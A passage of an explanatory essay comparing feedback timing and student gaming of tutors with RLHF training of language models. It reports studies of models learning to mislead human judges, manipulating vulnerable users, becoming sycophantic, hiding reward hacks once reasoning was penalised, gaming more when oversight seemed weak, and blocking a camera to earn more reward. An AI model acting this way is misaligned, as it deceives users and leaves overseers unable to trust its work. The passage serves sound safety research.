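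Two later trials also found no difference. In *To wait or not to wait*, Smith, Ngo and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 1,629 students to immediate or delayed feedback during two hours of algebra practice in an online tutor. Both groups improved equally. In *Timing's not everything*, Ryan, Judd and colleagues (2024) gave 41 medical students feedback after each question or after a block of questions. Timing had no significant effect on their performance on new questions that day or a week later, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect.

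Meta-analyses of computer-based learning differ on whether immediate or delayed feedback helps more. In *Effects of feedback in a computer based learning environment* (2015), delayed feedback was associated with smaller benefits. Clearing House Unterricht's *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026) summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Cai and colleagues, in which delayed feedback improved learning by 0.56 standard deviations and immediate feedback by 0.41. However, only 7 studies used delayed feedback, compared with 38 that used immediate feedback, and the summary does not mark the difference as significant.

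The results of the two meta-analyses agree much more on the content of feedback than on its timing. Explanations improved learning by 0.49 standard deviations in the first and 0.69 in the second. Giving the correct answer improved it by 0.32 and 0.36, and marking an answer right or wrong by only 0.05 and 0.23.

Part of the disagreement about timing may come from differing definitions. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Immediate Text-Based Feedback Timing on Foreign Language Online Assignments* that researchers define "immediate feedback" inconsistently. For Andes it means within seconds of a step, for Ryan's medical students it meant after each question, and for Mullet's engineering students it meant days later, after the homework deadline.

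### Reduced feedback in motor learning

The argument for giving students less feedback draws heavily on research into how people learn movements, where the guidance hypothesis predicts that constant feedback helps during practice but does harm later. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, pooled 61 papers with 2,228 participants to test this prediction. Reducing feedback had no significant effect during practice, straight afterwards or in later tests. The hypothesis also predicts that the effect will change between practice and the later tests, but they found no significant change.

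*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, a preregistered analysis, focused on tests taken after practice. It found 74 suitable articles, but most lacked the necessary data, which left 37 studies with 1,145 people. Reduced feedback had an effect of 0.06 standard deviations on immediate tests and 0.21 on delayed ones, typically taken about a day later. The guidance hypothesis predicts a larger effect on delayed tests, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.47).

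McKay and colleagues also examined whether publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than null ones, had distorted this research. They used z-curve, which estimates from published results how likely the studies were to detect a real effect. It suggested that the studies were severely underpowered, meaning far too small to detect a real effect reliably. An underpowered study reaches statistical significance mostly when chance has exaggerated the effect, so if journals prefer significant results, the published effects will be too large.

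McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022) estimated the size of this distortion in a related area, self-controlled practice, where learners make some decisions about their own practice, such as when to get feedback. They found substantial selection in which results were published. After correcting for it, they estimated the benefit of self-controlled practice at about 0.11 standard deviations and described it as not currently distinguishable from zero.

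The guidance hypothesis may still be true, since a collection of small studies can miss a real effect as easily as it can exaggerate one. But it is much less certain than its place in textbooks suggests, and AI developers should be wary of citing it as a reason to collect fewer labels.

### Five possible causes and their counterparts in models

Several causes with opposite effects could produce an average effect near zero. A tutoring result can apply to AI training only if something like its cause is also present in the trained model.

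Delayed feedback is usually thought to help students because it makes them return to the material later, which spaces out their study. *Distributed practice in verbal recall tasks* (2006) reviewed 317 experiments on how people remember material they study more than once, and found that the best gap between sessions depends on how long they need to remember it. But a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same during a pause, so the pause itself can't strengthen or weaken anything the model has learned.

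Developers can also train a model on the same scored output several times without delaying the first update. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried one, two and three updates on each batch of outputs. With extra updates, policies of 410 million and 1 billion parameters reached higher quality from the same number of outputs, but they also drifted further from their starting point. Repeating feedback therefore has some value for models, but this is not a reason to delay it.

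Forgetting can make delayed feedback worse or better for a student. After a week, she may not remember why she wrote the line that her teacher marked wrong. But the psychologists Kulhavy and Anderson suggested in 1972 that a forgotten mistake no longer competes with the right answer, so a late correction is easier to remember. Neither effect applies to a model whose exact output is preserved in a training log. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013), a standard theoretical treatment, Joulani, György and Szepesvári assume that every late judgement carries a timestamp identifying the decision it belongs to. TAMER had to estimate which action the trainer meant because a key press carries no such stamp. Even with a timestamp, the policy may have changed since the judged action, in which case the label describes an older version.

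A learner can become dependent on guidance only if it can use feedback to fix its current attempt. In ordinary RLHF, the policy finishes its answer before the reward model scores it, so it never receives a score while writing, and after release it receives no scores at all. The policy can become dependent only on something in its input, such as the partial solutions that some developers put in prompts. Removing those partial solutions is comparable to a tutor withdrawing help in a way that collecting fewer labels is not.

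Motivation has no counterpart in models. Jones (2026), in *Feedback timing*, cites studies in which quizzes with immediate feedback improved students' engagement, confidence and results. A schedule that students dislike could also harm learning because they read less of the feedback, whereas training software processes an old label as thoroughly as a new one.

Prior knowledge is the most promising candidate for a shared reason that timing matters in people and models. Some educators recommend delaying feedback for students who can already find their own mistakes, which makes sense because beginners are more likely to build on an error. But the evidence is limited. The 2015 meta-analysis of computer-based feedback found signs that immediate feedback suits simple learning and delayed feedback suits more complex learning, but the interaction between timing and complexity was not significant.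 In RLHF, a model's size and pretraining take the place of prior knowledge, and delay seems to harm larger policies less, though perhaps for other reasons.

### How much staleness RLHF tolerates

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for language models, the policy generates a batch of answers, the evaluator scores them, and training updates the policy before it generates more. Lambert calls this on-policy training because the policy always learns from its own current behaviour. It wastes computing time because some processors are idle while others generate answers or train, and the whole batch is delayed until its longest answer is finished.

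Asynchronous training avoids the waiting by letting the policy write new answers while training continues on earlier ones. The policy then learns from answers an older version wrote, a problem called staleness. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) explains that an answer can go stale both while the model is writing it and while it waits to be used in training. In some systems, different versions of the policy write different parts of a single answer.

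Noukhovitch and colleagues measured how much training on older outputs harms performance on a standard task, summarising Reddit posts. A policy with 410 million parameters generated $N$ batches of summaries at a time, then trained on one batch per update. With $N=1$, every update used fresh summaries. With $N=64$, the last update in each round used summaries from 63 updates earlier, and the policy generated new ones only four times in the 256-update run. The researchers used a large gold model to measure how often the policy's summaries beat human ones.

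With PPO, the algorithm that Liang and colleagues also used for their shopping chatbots, the policy did best when trained on fresh summaries. Using two batches at a time barely reduced quality, but after that quality fell roughly with the logarithm of $N$. Stale data slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point, but at a given distance from that point, quality was about the same at every level of staleness.

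Online direct preference optimisation was the only method that still learned reasonably well with $N=64$. In this method, the policy generates two new answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the better one, and training raises its probability relative to the other. Stale data also harmed it less as the policy grew. For a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, even the worst result, with $N=64$, was close to the best, whereas the smallest policy did much worse at some high values of $N$. A larger reward model did not have the same effect.

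Noukhovitch and colleagues then ran asynchronous training with answers only one update old. A chatbot with 8 billion parameters trained this way beat human-written answers 57.2% of the time, the same as with on-policy training, and the training took 38% less time. On grade-school mathematics, a smaller model scored 52.6% after 129 minutes of asynchronous training and 52.2% after 218 minutes of on-policy training. A short delay is therefore worthwhile if it keeps the hardware busy.

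Longer delays cause trouble partly because of how algorithms correct for them. They commonly give each answer an importance weight, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. For a whole answer, the ratios for individual tokens (words or pieces of words) multiply together. If each of 100 tokens has become just 5% more likely, the weight is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131. One such answer can overwhelm the rest of the batch. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

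$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of answer $i$. If 99 answers have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 131, the batch of 100 is worth only about three.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a collapse in the effective sample size reliably predicts unstable updates. Their method takes smaller steps when the effective sample size is low, and it kept training stable even with answers 128 updates old. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) also reports a method that kept its accuracy high as delays grew, on tasks that included learning from preferences. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), a method that reuses older answers matched or beat a standard on-policy algorithm in competition mathematics and programming.

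Counting updates doesn't fully measure staleness, because the policy may change a little or a lot with each one. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, let the policy learn for $S$ updates before it refreshed the copy that wrote the answers. They varied $S$ and the learning rate $\eta$, which controls the size of each update. Training stayed stable roughly as long as

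$$S\eta \lesssim \text{constant}$$

so a team that doubles the interval between refreshes has to halve the learning rate. Song and colleagues used no special correction for stale answers, and the constant depends on the model and the training setup.

Rewards can rise for a long time in training above this limit, even if the run later collapses. In runs that collapsed, the number of updates before the collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate, so halving the rate could double the period of rising rewards without removing the instability. A developer who tested a long delay in a short run might wrongly conclude that the delay was safe.

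Delay therefore matters for different reasons in people and models. A student forgets over a weekend even if she does no work. If developers stop training over the weekend while contractors label the latest outputs, those labels are as relevant on Monday as they would have been on Friday. They become less relevant only if the policy has continued to learn in the meantime.

The experiments also leave out human labeling, the slowest part of RLHF. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' main experiments, a fixed reward model scored the answers, and Song and colleagues used rewards that a program could verify. When human labels are late, the reward model also lacks information about the policy's newest outputs, and correcting the importance weights can't supply it. This missing information probably explains part of the advantage that Asghari and colleagues found for updating after every batch. A company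 that tolerates a delay of 128 updates between scoring and training can't assume that it can leave its reward model unchanged for as long.

### What delay costs in simple bandit problems

Theorists have studied delay most thoroughly in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees the reward only for the one it chose. They measure the cost of learning by regret, which is how much less the learner earned than it would have with the best single option throughout. If $r_t(a)$ is the reward for option $a$ in round $t$ and the learner chose $a_t$, the regret after $n$ rounds is

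$$R_n=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{n}r_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{n}r_t(a_t)$$

For example, suppose users like a chatbot's short answers 70% of the time and its long answers 50% of the time. Each long answer adds 0.2 to the expected regret. If feedback arrives 50 answers late, the chatbot may produce as many as 50 additional long answers before it learns to stop, which would increase the expected regret by up to 10. After that, the delay adds very little regret, however long the chatbot runs.

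Joulani and colleagues proved that this pattern holds in general for stochastic problems, where each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution. If $R'_n$ is the bound on regret without delay and $G$ is the largest number of judgements outstanding at any time, then

$$R_n \le R'_n + O(G)$$

Irregular delays make little difference. If delays are random but average 100 rounds, their formula gives an expected value of $G$ of at most about 180 over 10,000 rounds.

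Delay is more harmful in adversarial problems, where rewards can change in any way at all. There, the bound becomes

$$R_n \le (1+G)\,R'_{n/(1+G)}$$

The formula comes from the following method. If feedback always arrives 99 rounds late, the learner runs 100 copies of an ordinary algorithm and rotates among them, so that each copy gets its feedback before its next turn. But each copy handles only 1% of the rounds and learns only from those. The table assumes that regret without delay grows as $\sqrt{n}$, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the constant hidden in $O(G)$ is 1.

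| Rounds | Bound without delay | Delay of 99 rounds, stochastic rewards | Delay of 99 rounds, adversarial rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 199 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,099 | 10,000 |

With stochastic rewards, the delay doubles the bound in the short run but raises it by only a tenth in the long run. With adversarial rewards, the delay makes the bound ten times as high in both the short and long run. Delay does so much harm in the adversarial case because the rewards may have changed by the time the learner hears about them. Joulani and colleagues did not know whether their adversarial bound was the best possible when the learner sees only some of the rewards. *A Unified Analysis of Nonstochastic Delayed Feedback for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits, Linear Bandits* (2023) later separated the effect of delay in such problems from the effect of seeing only the chosen option's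 reward.

RLHF resembles the stochastic case to the extent that people's preferences stay the same. A label recording that one answer beat another is still accurate a month later, even if the policy no longer produces either answer. But a bandit learner can switch to the best option as soon as it identifies that option, whereas a policy changes gradually and its training determines which outputs people see next, a feedback loop that the bounds don't cover.

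Regret also counts every mistake the learner makes while learning, whereas developers who train a model before release care mostly about the final version. Delay should matter more to a company like Cursor, whose users experience those mistakes. Until recently, the theory was also mostly limited to numerical rewards. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) extends it to learners that use neural networks and find out only which of two options won, with feedback that may arrive late or not at all.

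### Which tutoring findings carry over

The claim that delayed feedback improves memory shouldn't carry over to RLHF, because it depends on a gap in study that doesn't help a model. The claim that sparse feedback makes learners independent shouldn't carry over either, and it isn't well established even for people. A developer may have good reasons to collect fewer labels or to collect them later, but those reasons concern cost or, as with hindsight feedback, what the judge can know.

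The finding that content matters more than timing also seems worth testing on models. In both meta-analyses of computer-based learning, explanations helped students much more than being told only whether an answer was right, and a preference label contains even less information than that. Explanations could help models for a similar reason, since a comment that identifies an error rules out many wrong accounts of a low score. If so, asking overseers for a reason may improve training more than asking them to answer faster. Writing a reason also takes longer than picking a winner, so a fair comparison would have to count minutes of human work rather than labels.

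It is also plausible that more capable learners can wait longer for feedback. The experiments on expertise reversal support the broader idea that such learners need less help, though the evidence about timing is weak, and Noukhovitch and colleagues' larger policies coped better with delayed feedback. But a good student copes with delay by checking her own work, which those policies were not trained to do. A larger policy's answers may simply change less from one update to the next. If so, the pattern could hold for both kinds of learner without supporting the same advice. A teacher could delay feedback so that a good student learns to find her own mistakes, but a developer would gain only faster training.

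Feedback can go stale as the learner changes, which may be a stronger reason for prompt feedback in models than in students. A student who gets back an essay from last term can see that she no longer makes some of the mistakes in it, and can skip those comments. A standard training update includes no such check, so it changes the policy in response to an old answer unless the developers have built in a correction. Even with a correction, the old answer may provide little information about what the policy does now.

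## Does the learner exploit whoever is judging it?

Prompt feedback on a learner's latest work can still teach the wrong lesson if the learner has found a way to earn approval without doing the task properly. Students do this with tutoring software, and models in training do it with the people and programs that score them. More feedback may then discourage the trick or reward it, depending on whether the judge can detect it.

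### How students game a tutor

Education researchers say that a student is gaming the system when she gets right answers by exploiting a tutoring program's hints and feedback instead of thinking about the material. She breaks no rule, so this isn't quite cheating. Baker's *Gaming the System* traces the first report of it to 1973, when students took computer lessons by teletype.

Hint abuse is one way a student can exploit a tutor. Many tutors offer a sequence of hints that starts with a general pointer and ends with the answer. A student can click through the hints too fast to read them and copy the answer from the last one. LearnLab's *Help abuse* cites a study of a geometry tutor in which students misused hints in 36% of their actions, or 14% if a burst of rapid requests counts as one action.

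The other form is systematic guessing. A student types 1, 2, 3, 4, or ticks each box in turn, until the tutor accepts an answer. This works only because the tutor responds at once and lets her try again. Many tutors count only first attempts when they decide whether a student has mastered a skill, so a guesser shouldn't be able to advance. She sometimes can, because the tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats ones she has seen, and because teachers sometimes move slow students on to keep them from falling too far behind the class.

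In 2004, Baker, Corbett and colleagues reported in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* how often students gamed the tutor. They studied 70 students aged about 12 to 14, who spent two class periods learning to draw scatterplots. An observer watched one student at a time for 20 seconds while appearing to look at someone else. Over 563 observations, students spent about 3% of their time gaming and 11% chatting about other things. Yet gaming was the only off-task behaviour that correlated significantly with scores on the test afterwards (−0.38). The correlation was −0.19 for chatting and −0.08 for solitary distractions such as reading a magazine.

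| Students | Number | Score before the lesson | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed frequently | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never gamed, and also scored low before | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| All who never gamed | 53 | 49% | 78% |

*Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?*, a later paper by Baker, Roll and colleagues, reports that in the 2004 study, students who frequently gamed the system learned 38% less than students who never did, after controlling for their scores before the lesson.

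This is a correlation, and it depends on eight students. The gap between them and the 24 others who started from a similarly low score was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). A student who finds scatterplots unusually hard may both game more and learn less, and a short pretest can't fully measure that difficulty. Boredom is a less likely explanation, because the frequent gamers spent about as much time on other distractions as everyone else (15% against 14%).

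### Harmless gaming, and lessons that invite it

Some gaming does no apparent damage. A student loses little by skipping through a step she already understands. Baker's group trained a program to detect gaming from the tutor's logs, and the program separated two groups of gaming students who had looked identical to human observers. Only one of the groups still learned, and the students who didn't learn tended to game on the hardest steps. In a further study of 102 students, this harmful gaming was again associated with lower test scores (a correlation of −0.33 after controlling for earlier scores), while the harmless kind showed no significant relationship.

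Questionnaire answers showed no correlation (0.00) between harmful gaming and caring more about doing well than about learning, which the group had suspected was why students game. Students who cared more about doing well worked slowly and avoided errors. Harmful gamers liked computers and the tutor slightly less than other students did, though it isn't clear why that would lead them to game.

Gaming seems to depend more on the lesson than on the student. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* (Huang, Dang and colleagues) describes an analysis of a year of records from 22 lessons in an algebra tutor. Features of the lessons explained more of the variation in gaming than characteristics of the students did, and students gamed more when a lesson was abstract, ambiguous or unclearly presented. If this is right, a teacher who sees a lot of gaming should check the exercises before blaming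 the students.

A count of gaming can easily mislead, as Huang and colleagues found when they applied an existing detector to a new version of an algebra tutor. The detector looks for 13 patterns, such as a string of similar wrong answers. It flagged 18% of actions, compared with 3.5% and 6.8% in earlier studies, and the flags had no relationship with learning. In one version of the tutor, students it flagged more often scored higher on the final test. The stronger students had moved quickly to later units, where they chose answers from drop-down menus, and students of all abilities guessed more with menus. When Huang and colleagues instead compared each student with what was normal for the type of task, their estimates of gaming were more closely related to poor learning.

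### What happens when tutors resist

Designers of tutors first tried to make gaming harder. They introduced hint sequences partly because students had overused an earlier feature that gave the answer on demand. When students began clicking through the sequences, some designers removed the final hint and others made students wait before each new one. Baker and colleagues warned that this could become an arms race, and that the obstacles might hold back most students, who use hints properly.

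A test of delayed hints supports part of that warning. *The Effect of Assistance on Gamers* (Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which students were told to ask for hints only if they really needed them and had to wait ten seconds for a hint. Students of all kinds asked for fewer hints, but overall they performed no better. The students who knew least may have gained a little, but the sample was too small to confirm this. In two other studies, showing students graphs of their own behaviour reduced gaming, but neither study measured learning.

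The most successful countermeasure gave students extra exercises on material they had gamed their way past. It also included an animated dog that looked pleased when a student made an effort and frustrated when she gamed. Students with this version gamed less and did better on the test afterwards than a control group. The exercises remove much of the reason for gaming, since a student who skips a step soon meets the same material again. But they are also extra practice, which may account for some of the improvement in test scores.

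Vanacore and colleagues tested a blunter remedy in a randomised trial with 779 students. About half had hints and immediate marking on every algebra problem and could keep trying until they were right. The others could submit only one answer per problem and saw hints and marks only at the end of the problem set, so they couldn't abuse hints or guess repeatedly while they worked.

This created a puzzle for the analysis, because nobody could observe which students in the delayed group would have gamed if they had been able to. Vanacore and colleagues first measured gaming in the immediate group. They worked out how it related to information they had on everyone, such as earlier test scores, anxiety about mathematics and how fast students rushed through the initial tests. They then used that relationship to estimate each delayed student's tendency to game. If $\alpha$ is this tendency, the benefit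 of immediate feedback in standard deviations was about

$$0.06-0.11\,\alpha$$

| Tendency to game | Average $\alpha$ | Benefit of immediate over delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of students | −1.05 | 0.18 |
| Second quarter | −0.23 | 0.09 |
| Third quarter | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Highest quarter | 0.76 | −0.02 |

The model estimated a 93% probability that the benefit of immediate feedback shrinks as the tendency to game rises. Immediate feedback therefore seems to help students who use it as intended and do almost nothing for those most inclined to game it. The latter learned much less than other students whether feedback was immediate or delayed. The average effect was 0.06, but it was three times as large in the quarter of students least inclined to game, which is a reason not to treat near-zero averages in other trials of timing as proof that timing never matters to anyone.

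Vanacore and colleagues suggest switching off immediate feedback only for students whom the software detects gaming, but they didn't test this. Detecting gaming may not change much by itself. Baker notes that a student in a laboratory will stop gaming when a researcher asks, but a student in a classroom usually starts again once the teacher walks away. His group once considered giving teachers an "effort meter" to use in grading, but realized that a student could learn to make the software rate her as trying. RLHF puts a policy in roughly the same position as that student, because its reward depends on what a judge believes about its work.

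### Models that mislead their judges

A policy can exploit a frozen reward model by finding outputs that people never labelled. Collecting new labels often fixes this, but only if people can recognise the exploit, and some exploits fool people too.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) showed this with ordinary training methods and rewards that nobody had designed to be hackable. People with limited time judged a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems, before and after RLHF. The researchers could check each judgement against the right answers. After RLHF, the model was no better at either task, but people approved its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

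If half of a model's answers are wrong both before and after training, a 24-point rise in how often people approve wrong answers would raise its overall approval rate by 12 points without making it more accurate. A developer who watched only the approval rate would conclude that training was working. Wen and colleagues found that the model misled people by selecting or inventing supporting evidence, arguing consistently for false conclusions and making subtle errors about cause and effect. The study took 150 hours of people's time and its models are far behind current ones, but newer models can presumably argue for a wrong answer at least as well.

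Ordinary users can be even easier to exploit than paid judges. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, similar to the thumbs-up ratings people give chatbots. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with the rest.

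Random checks can easily miss that pattern because few of the conversations involve a vulnerable user. Williams and Carroll also tried safety training and filtering by a second language model during the process. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation that got past the filter, much as students learned to click through hints when tutors stopped giving answers on demand.

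### The flattering GPT-4o update

This problem appeared on a large scale on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The chatbot praised poor ideas, and OpenAI said it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so the new reward pushed the model towards agreeing. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations may have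 made the sycophancy worse.

The tests before release did not stop it. Standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose to trust the evaluation and trial results. The trial couldn't have served as an independent check, because it relied on the same kind of short-term approval that had caused the problem.

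In an earlier post, OpenAI said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. On this account, part of the problem was that feedback came too early. A user might click thumbs-up right after reading that her business plan is brilliant, before she has tried to carry it out. This is OpenAI's own explanation of its mistake, and the company didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward.

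### Learning to keep quiet about shortcuts

By 2026, much of the concern about exploitation had moved to models that reason at length before they answer. Their written reasoning gives an overseer another chance to catch an exploit, since a model that plans to take a shortcut often writes down its plan. Penalising any shortcut that appears in the reasoning can be risky, as Google discovered by accident.

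Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. Terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, which would look like success to anyone who monitored only the reasoning. But signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

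The two increases compound. If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate. This is the best evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it, because it makes a natural decline over training a less likely explanation. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

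Anthropic has made a similar mistake more than once. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, the company accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the training signal in around 8% of episodes. Redwood Research considers this harmful in itself because it gives overseers less reason to trust that the reasoning is candid. It adds that Anthropic didn't rely much on its models' reasoning when arguing that they were safe, and that OpenAI seems to have avoided the error.

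Models can also adjust their behaviour to the judge they expect. *why do models task game*, an investigation of several recent models, found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on what it believed about oversight, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether it would get points for partial success. This suggests that its gaming is more than a crude habit. The behaviour resembles that of the student who starts gaming again when the teacher leaves. A test in which the model knows it is closely supervised may therefore underestimate how often it games elsewhere.

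### When more labels make the exploit stronger

Continued feedback protects against some kinds of exploitation and worsens others. Suppose overseers compare an honest answer with one that is wrong but persuasive. They choose the honest answer if they notice the error and the persuasive one if they don't.

If labellers notice that the persuasive answer is dishonest 60% of the time, and choose the honest answer whenever they do, a reward model trained on only ten of their labels could still learn to favour the persuasive answer, which has a 17% chance of getting a majority. With 100 labels this chance falls below 2%, so collecting more labels fixes the problem.

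Now suppose the overseers notice the fault only 40% of the time. The arithmetic is the same with the answers swapped. After ten labels, there is a 17% chance that the honest answer wins a majority by luck, and after 100 that chance has nearly disappeared. The reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula settles at $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, in favour of the wrong answer. More labels make the reward model better at predicting what these overseers choose, and so more reliable in rewarding the exploit.

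Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but not a blind spot that overseers share. Hiring more people helps with a shared blind spot only if some of them can see what the others miss. In this example, raising the detection rate from 20% to 40% shrinks the reward for the persuasive answer but leaves it positive, while raising the rate from 40% to 60% turns that reward into a penalty. Support for overseers, such as more time or a tool that checks citations, could therefore help far more than extra labels if it raises their detection rate above 50%.

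The share of errors that overseers catch also falls during training, because the policy makes fewer of the errors that lose reward and keeps the ones overseers miss. Wen and colleagues saw something like this in programming, where the trained model's faulty code tended to pass the tests that human judges wrote for it. Collecting fresh labels on the latest outputs trains the policy sooner toward errors that go unnoticed. The success of continuing feedback in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari games therefore doesn't show that it would work when overseers have five minutes to check an unfamiliar legal argument.

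Before deciding how often to collect labels, a team needs to know how often its judges approve answers they should reject. It can estimate this by including some problems with known answers, as Wen and colleagues did, and tracking false approvals separately from overall approval. If false approvals rise during training, collecting more labels from the same judges will probably make the problem worse.

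### Judging late or approving early

Two proposed remedies call for opposite timing. In hindsight feedback, the judge waits until the consequences are known. In the other, the judge decides whether to approve each step before its outcome is known, and later results never affect the reward for that step.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed the early version in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages an action at time $t$ in proportion to all the reward that follows it, which is roughly

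$$r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval of the action:

$$r_t+A(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $A$ is the overseer's forecast of how useful action $a_t$ will be in situation $s_t$. The forecast takes later effects into account, but the policy gets no credit for what actually happens after the action. Training therefore gives it no incentive to set up an exploit that would succeed only several steps later.

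In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward when the program passed those tests. Under ordinary training, a model can earn more by writing easy tests. In an example with invented numbers, its program passes easy tests 95% of the time and thorough ones 60% of the time, so the average final reward is 0.95 with easy tests and 0.60 with thorough ones. With MONA, an overseer scores the tests before the program exists. In the same example, the overseer might give the easy tests 0.2 and the thorough ones 0.8, which would reward the model for writing thorough tests. In the experiment, ordinary training produced this kind of exploit and MONA avoided it.

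A simpler experiment used a grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task once one box was in. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could collect reward for pushing in more. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. In such a test, the overseer can prevent the scheme without recognising it, as long as blocking the camera doesn't look useful to them.

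The two remedies protect against different failures:

| What the policy does | If the judge waits for the outcome | If the judge approves steps in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a customer that a television has a feature it lacks | The customer finds out and marks it down | The claim earns approval if the judge believes it |
| Writes weak tests that its own program will pass | The program passes, so the weak tests earn reward | The judge sees weak tests and withholds approval |
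| Makes a false claim that nobody can ever check | The claim earns reward | The claim earns reward |

MONA does not prevent exploits that fit into one step, such as the flattering replies that were most of what went wrong with GPT-4o. Judging replies in hindsight helps with these if the flattery has visible consequences soon enough. But waiting for outcomes gives the policy an incentive to influence how those outcomes look, and a long task offers many opportunities to do so.

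MONA also prevents a policy from discovering a good plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer, because those steps never receive credit for the success they lead to. This is a serious limitation in fields such as mathematics, where training on final answers has produced large gains and a program can check the result. It is more acceptable for an agent that controls its own tests or monitoring, because there an unexpected route to a high score is as likely to be an exploit as a good plan.

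The remedies are hard to combine. If overseers wait to see how a task turned out and then approve the steps that led to success, their approval lets the later reward influence the learner, and MONA's protection is lost. Developers could instead show overseers the outcomes of past tasks to improve their forecasts, but overseers who learn over many rounds that certain odd steps precede high scores may start to approve those steps without understanding them. A sensible division would be to use hindsight for advice, where the person affected can tell a good result from a bad one, and approval in advance where the policy can tamper with the evidence.

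### What the learner takes away

Gaming harms students and models in different ways. A student who types 1, 2, 3, 4 until the tutor accepts an answer finishes the step knowing no more about scatterplots than before. She may pick up a bad habit, but the main harm is that she missed the lesson, which shows as soon as she takes a test without the tutor.

Training reinforces a model's exploits because each update makes whatever earned the reward more likely. A policy that wins approval by inventing evidence therefore gets better at inventing it and keeps doing so after training ends. A later test may not reveal this, because the people judging it often have the same blind spots. Models also have no clear counterpart to harmless gaming by students, such as clicking past a step they already understand. A policy that takes a shortcut on an easy problem is still rewarded for it and may use the same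 shortcut on a hard one.

This also limits what developers can borrow from tutors. Extra exercises on gamed material helped students by giving them another chance to do the thinking they had avoided. If developers gave a policy extra prompts of the kind it had exploited but kept the same judge, the policy would get more practice at the exploit.

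## How much careful feedback can a person give?

Even overseers who know what to look for get tired, bored and careless. People who favour frequent feedback, or feedback throughout training, mostly treat the thousandth label as being as good as the first. Those who favour reducing feedback over time, or asking only when the learner is unsure, assume that human attention runs out. Rationing questions makes sense if judging uses up a person's care, but if care depends more on how the work is arranged, a team could get more careful feedback from the same people by changing the arrangement.

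### What a tired label is worth

Suppose an overseer compares two answers, either of which is equally likely to be better, and picks the wrong one at random with probability $e$. Information theory measures how much her label reveals in bits. A label that is always right is worth 1 bit, and hers is worth

$$1+e\log_2 e+(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

| Error rate | Bits per label | Labels that equal one perfect label |
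|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 |

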